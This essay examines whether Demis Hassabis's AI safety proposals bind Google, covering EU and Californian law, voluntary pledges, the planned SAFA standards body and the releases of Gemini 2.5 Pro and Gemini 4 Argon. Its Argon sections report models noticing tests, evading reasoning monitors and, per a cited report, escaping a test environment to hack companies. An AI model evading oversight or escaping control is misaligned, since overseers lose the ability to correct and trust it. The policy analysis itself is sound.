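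In Dublin on 14 October, Hassabis said that an international standards body would eventually be needed. The American body he wanted first still did not exist, and his end-of-year target was eleven weeks away.

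## Whether any of the proposals binds Google

None of Hassabis's proposals imposes a duty on Google. The company would break no commitment in his 2023 interview, his Davos remarks or his July 2026 essay if it released a new Gemini model without showing it to any outsider. Google's existing duties come from European and Californian law, pledges it has signed and its own rules.

### Hassabis's words and Google's policy

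Neither Hassabis's 2023 interview nor the paper by Ho and colleagues committed Google to anything. At Davos, Hassabis supported a pause only if the whole world agreed.

The July essay comes closest to a promise, since it describes what frontier laboratories would do. But Hassabis wrote in the conditional, made the sharing voluntary and named a recipient that did not exist. Google appears only in the job title in his signature. He published the essay on his own Substack page and did not offer Google's next model for review in it.

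Readers could still take the title as a sign of the company's backing. Hassabis was running the laboratory that builds Gemini, and in a 12 September post on X, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), he referred to "our proposal" for a standards body. "Our" might mean Google, or only Hassabis and the people who had helped him.

Google set out its own position in its June white paper. The two documents agree on a good deal, but Google announced the white paper almost three weeks before the essay, so it cannot count as the company's adoption of Hassabis's plan. The white paper is also advice to lawmakers, so Google would not be breaking a commitment by waiting for Congress to pass the rules it recommends.

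### A standards body without the government

Google has since gone further in talks with its rivals. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Rubio-Licht (2026) reports, citing CNN, that Hassabis's July essay prompted the talks and that they began before September's alarm about AI safety. If CNN is right, the essay influenced people at companies, including some of Hassabis's own colleagues.

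The three companies hope to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to run it.

Like Hassabis's plan, SAFA takes FINRA as its model. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the laboratories had first wanted federal oversight. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's story, the White House's draft order for a public-private regulator stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed the idea. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards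 among themselves before the government became more involved.

SAFA's planners want it to support outside testing before deployment, write rules for reporting safety incidents and accredit independent auditors. They also want it to spell out how laboratories should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made. This could matter most for Google, because many of its promises are too vague to tell whether it has kept them. The planners have not settled whether SAFA would test models itself, how it would divide the work with CAISI, the US government's testing centre, or who could join. They expect its first round of assessments not to cover Meta and many open-source developers.

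SAFA would keep the industry half of Hassabis's plan and drop the federal supervisor and the compulsory stage. It could still bind Google through a contract, if members agreed to submit their models and to pay a penalty when they did not. Without such a contract, a member that disliked a ruling could leave. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had earlier founded an industry body with similar aims, the Frontier Model Forum. 李 cites a person who had worked with the forum and who observed that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up another organisation. The most relevant part of SAFA's charter will be what it says about a member that refuses to comply.

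### The laws and pledges that apply to Google now

| Source of the duty | What Google must do | Force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test its most powerful general-purpose models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | Law, with fines |
| EU code of practice | Usually, have independent outsiders evaluate those models | Voluntary to sign; a way to show compliance with the Act |
| California's frontier AI law | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Law, with civil penalties |
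| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Set risk thresholds, and hold back a model whose risks it cannot keep below them | Voluntary, no penalty |
| Frontier Safety Framework | Test models against Google's own danger thresholds and respond when they come close | Company policy, which Google can rewrite |
| Access for American and British testers | Let government experts examine models early | Voluntary |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Run internal controls and have an outsider audit them | Voluntary, no penalty |

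The EU AI Act is the strongest of these. Its heavier duties apply to developers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These developers must evaluate their models, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with Google's revenue, the maximum is billions of euros.

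Google signed the code of practice that accompanies the EU AI Act in 2025, although Kent Walker warned that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe. Signatories of the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators examine their most powerful models. They may skip this if a model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early enough but found no suitable evaluator. The code sets no 30-day period or common pass mark. But under it Google has already agreed to outside testing backed by a regulator, which Hassabis's essay proposes only for a later stage and only in the United States.

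Google came closest to promising a pause in the Seoul commitments, which it and other developers made at an AI summit in South Korea in May 2024. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. However, each company sets its own thresholds and could set them high to avoid a pause. If a company broke its promise, others could criticise it but could not force it to stop.

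Google's thresholds are in its Frontier Safety Framework, which it first released in May 2024 and revised in February and September 2025. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the framework by then covered weapons information, hacking, the automation of AI research and harmful manipulation, and took a more exploratory approach to models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. In the first version, Google said it might pause deployment or further development of a model it could not make safe enough. That wording does not require a pause and leaves the decision to Google.

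Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Google must therefore follow its framework, but it may weaken the rules if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

Google's arrangements with government testers are looser. Hassabis told the Los Angeles Times in July that when Google's newest models reached certain scores, the company discussed them with the American government and the AI security institutes. Google DeepMind (2025) announced a wider partnership with the British institute in December 2025. That institute receives models before deployment under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

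The institute's access depends on governments as well as companies. The Indian Express mentions reports from September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. A company could therefore promise Britain early access in good faith, only for its own government to object.

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, signed the Accord for the company. He described it as a platform for the industry to cooperate on safety standards, according to Mint's *Sundar Pichai joins Trump, Zuckerberg, Musk to sign White House Super Intelligence*. Some of its terms are specific enough that Google could clearly breach them, for example by never hiring an outside auditor. Trump accurately called the Accord "morally binding".

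### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 critics accused Google of breaking one of these voluntary promises. According to a timeline published by the campaign group PauseAI, on 25 March Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental free for anyone to use without publishing any information about safety testing. PauseAI considered it arguably the most capable model that any company had released. On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company had not published a model card, the usual safety document, because it considered the release "experimental".

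In a Fortune (2025) article of 9 April, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology said the leading laboratories had promised such reports to the Biden administration in 2023 and made similar pledges in 2024 under a G7 code. Google had also promised at Seoul to be open with the public about how it carried out its commitments. A spokesperson said Google had tested the model internally before release but did not say whether the British or American institute had examined it. Google had given the British institute earlier generations of Gemini.

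Google published a model card later that month. It defended itself by calling the model "experimental", which is hard to accept because anyone could use the model for free, and the label did not change the risks to the public. But the pledges did not make clear what counted as a release or how soon a report had to follow, so Google could dispute that it had broken them.

The July plan has the same weakness. Hassabis wants developers to share a model up to 30 days before "release", but he doesn't define the word. A developer could call the first month of public use an experiment and share the model during that month. One sentence would fix this, such as "A model is released when anyone outside the company, other than its testers, can use it."

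### How Google handled Gemini 4 Argon

Gemini 4 Argon was Google's first flagship model after the essay. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced it on 30 September in *Gemini 4 Argon* as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. At first, Google released it only to vetted cybersecurity specialists, to keep it away from hackers.

The American government had early access to Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google as saying it was "actively engaged in the U.S. government's voluntary process for pre-release model access" while it gradually let more people use the model. The Standard's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* also describes the access as voluntary. In Britain, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said on 12 October that scientists at the AI Security Institute were "now conducting rigorous evaluations" of the latest models, including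 Argon.

Google therefore did share the model with outsiders before most people could use it. It is unclear how long they had, because the press accounts of Google's announcement and of Narayan's remarks do not give the date when either government received Argon. The British tests were still under way twelve days after the first specialists got access. Testing therefore continued after release if release means access for those specialists, but took place beforehand, as Hassabis wanted, if it means access for the general public. His plan set no minimum period for Google to meet.

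Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that the longest continuous access OpenAI gave an outside evaluator before deployment was between two and three weeks. Some of OpenAI's evaluators could use versions of a model without safety filters or without training to refuse harmful requests. A thirty-day review would be at least nine days longer, but a tester with access only to the finished product may learn less in a month than one with deeper access learns in two weeks.

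Google published far more about Gemini 4 Argon than it had about Gemini 2.5 Pro in its first weeks. On 13 October, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's approach to safety. The model card runs to 14 pages and the safety report to 217, according to *Gemini 4 Argon*, a post in Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, thezvi. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a general section on independent external testing and separate sections on outside tests for hacking, weapons information and manipulation.

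The findings were not all comfortable for the company. Google could not rule out that Argon, without its safeguards, was approaching three of its danger thresholds:

- one for help with high-impact cyberattacks;
- one for biological information that could lead to severe harm;
- one for the ability to evade or undermine human oversight.

Google said it had added safeguards in response. Under its framework, the company itself measured the danger, chose the safeguards and decided they were good enough. Under the later stage of the July plan, it would have had to convince someone outside the company that they were good enough.

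thezvi found the report frustrating, because it often gave scores with no way to tell what they meant. In several places Google compared Argon with whichever older Gemini model made it look better. The newsletter also noted that Argon is much more likely than earlier models to recognise that it is in a test, and that nobody is sure how far this affects the results. A standards body would face the same difficulty, but it would have no reason to choose flattering comparisons.

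Google did well on one practice Hassabis recommended, which was keeping a model's reasoning readable by people. Google monitors Argon's reasoning for signs of trouble and says it avoids training the model directly against these monitors, because that might teach the model to hide what it is doing. thezvi reports that Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but that the model can often evade the monitoring when it has a motive to, with some loss of performance on hard tasks.

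Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* mentions a September Wall Street Journal report that Gemini models had escaped their testing environment and hacked three companies. Testing before release would not have caught this failure, because it happened during testing, and the July plan has no rule for that stage.

Google handled Argon much as it would have under the voluntary stage of the July plan, but it is less clear that the plan was the reason. The June order already provided for early government access of up to 30 days, and Washington had recently frozen a rival's models. The Indian Express thought Google was keen to avoid a similar standoff. Google would probably have shared Argon even if Hassabis had never written the essay.

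### The pledge to let evaluators inside

Anthropic made a more specific promise on 12 September, when Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development and committed his company to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would "do the same", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*.

Such evaluators could see models during training and internal use, which a review shortly before launch would miss. The pledge is also easy to check, at least roughly, by seeing whether outsiders have that access after a few months.

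Google does not appear to have matched it. On the day Amodei published his essay, Hassabis wrote that it pointed towards "the right path forward" and that the details still needed work, which endorses the direction without promising anything. International Business Times reported that all four leading laboratories, including Google, had said they accept such evaluators, but Hassabis's post does not support that. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), written after the Accord, names only Anthropic and OpenAI as expanding their work with outside evaluators.

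Google has opened its models to outside testers in other ways. In December 2025 Google DeepMind named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the firms that had tested its models, including Gemini 3. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial the company started in August 2026, which uses cryptographically secure environments to make tests of private models more trustworthy. In principle, a double-blind test keeps the evaluator's questions secret from the developer and the developer's model secret from the evaluator. A standards body could use this method for its own secret tests, but an evaluator running such a test does not see what happens in the rest of the company.

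Anthropic and OpenAI have not yet proved much either. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that nobody has settled who will pay the evaluators, how much they will see or whom they will report to. OpenAI dismissed three employees in early October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, but two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says it is completing contracts with assessors. Google has avoided such trouble partly by promising less. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI have made a public promise of this kind that they can be judged against, and Google has not.

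### Attempts to bind Google from within

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders obtained a promise of an ethics board to oversee how Google used their technology. Google never publicly named the board's members. The founders later spent years seeking more independence, including a legal structure like a non-profit's, because they did not think a single company should control powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended those talks.

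Hassabis also sold the company on condition that its technology would not be used for purposes such as autonomous weapons, according to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* in Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. The newsletter discusses the 2026 resignation of Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who, by his account, had tried and failed to stop Google from letting the American defence department use its models for almost any purpose. It calls the episode "a cautionary tale".

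Hassabis and his co-founders sought limits on the company's power long before doing so was fashionable, in negotiations where they had something to lose. That makes it less likely that his later calls were only for show. But the limits did not hold, even though he had far more bargaining power when he was selling a sought-after company than he has had as an employee. The terms Google has signed are therefore a better guide to what it will do than his sincerity is.

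Hassabis's formal authority has since shrunk. On 5 August 2026, three weeks after he signed the essay as chief executive, Google announced that he would become chair of Google DeepMind and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and Gemini's development, and reports to Pichai. According to Nolan, the change formalised a shift already under way in Hassabis's work, from daily management to AGI strategy and scientific uses of AI. Hassabis also told staff that he would spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company.

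As chief executive, he could have told his own teams to give a tester a month with the next model, though Pichai could have overruled him. Now he would have to persuade Kavukcuoglu or Pichai to do it. The chair of a division does not have the powers of the chair of Alphabet's board, and nothing in the announcement gave him a veto over releases. In the autumn, Kavukcuoglu announced Argon and Pichai signed the Accord, which fits the new arrangement.

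He may have gained some influence in exchange. A chief scientist with no launch to defend can speak more freely about risk, and ministers may trust him more. He can also still advise Pichai. But although he speaks for the company when he says that laboratories should share their models, other people now control its releases.

### Whether the calls cost Google anything

Several critics think Hassabis has asked for too little. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of human extinction from AI, was glad that Hassabis acknowledged an "extremely intense" race but complained that the standards body would judge whether models were dangerous "with no plan for what to do once they are". Aaron Scher called the proposal "far too little too late". Soares slightly overstates his point, because a model that failed could eventually lose access to the American market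 and the essay allows for a coordinated slowdown. Neither measure would constrain Google until somebody else acted.

A harsher criticism is that the calls helped Google. In July its next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was already behind schedule, and Google later shelved it. A slowdown would have hurt the leading companies more than one trying to catch up. Clear federal rules would also have protected Google from a sudden order like the one that froze Anthropic's models, and a reputation for responsibility helps it sell AI to governments and hospitals.

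These motives may well have been present, but they don't explain everything. Hassabis has asked for international oversight since 2023, both when Google was ahead and when it was behind. He also held private briefings for months before the essay and arranged to discuss it with policymakers in Washington afterwards, which is more than he needed to do if he only wanted good publicity.

The main defence of Hassabis is that it is impractical for any company to slow down alone. If Google did, somebody else would build much the same technology. Investors also react quickly to changes at the company, as when Alphabet's shares fell by about 5% on the news of his change of role. On this view, Hassabis can reasonably call for rules that bind everyone and keep competing until they exist, just as a factory owner can campaign for a pollution law without closing the factory first.

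That is a good argument about slowing down, but a much weaker one about openness. Google could be more open without agreement from China or even OpenAI. It would lose little by publishing when outside testers received Argon and what kind of access they had. It could also let evaluators work inside the company, as two of its closest rivals have promised to do, and say now what counts as a release.

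For the steps that do depend on rivals, Google could make a conditional promise. For example, it could promise to give SAFA every frontier model at least 30 days before anyone outside the company uses it, starting when OpenAI and Anthropic sign the same terms. Google would be bound only if both rivals signed, and outsiders could then compare dates to check whether all three companies were complying. A common period for safety tests would probably be easier to defend under competition law than an agreement to slow research.

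Hassabis can no longer make that promise on his own authority, but Pichai can, and the talks on SAFA are an obvious place for him to do it.
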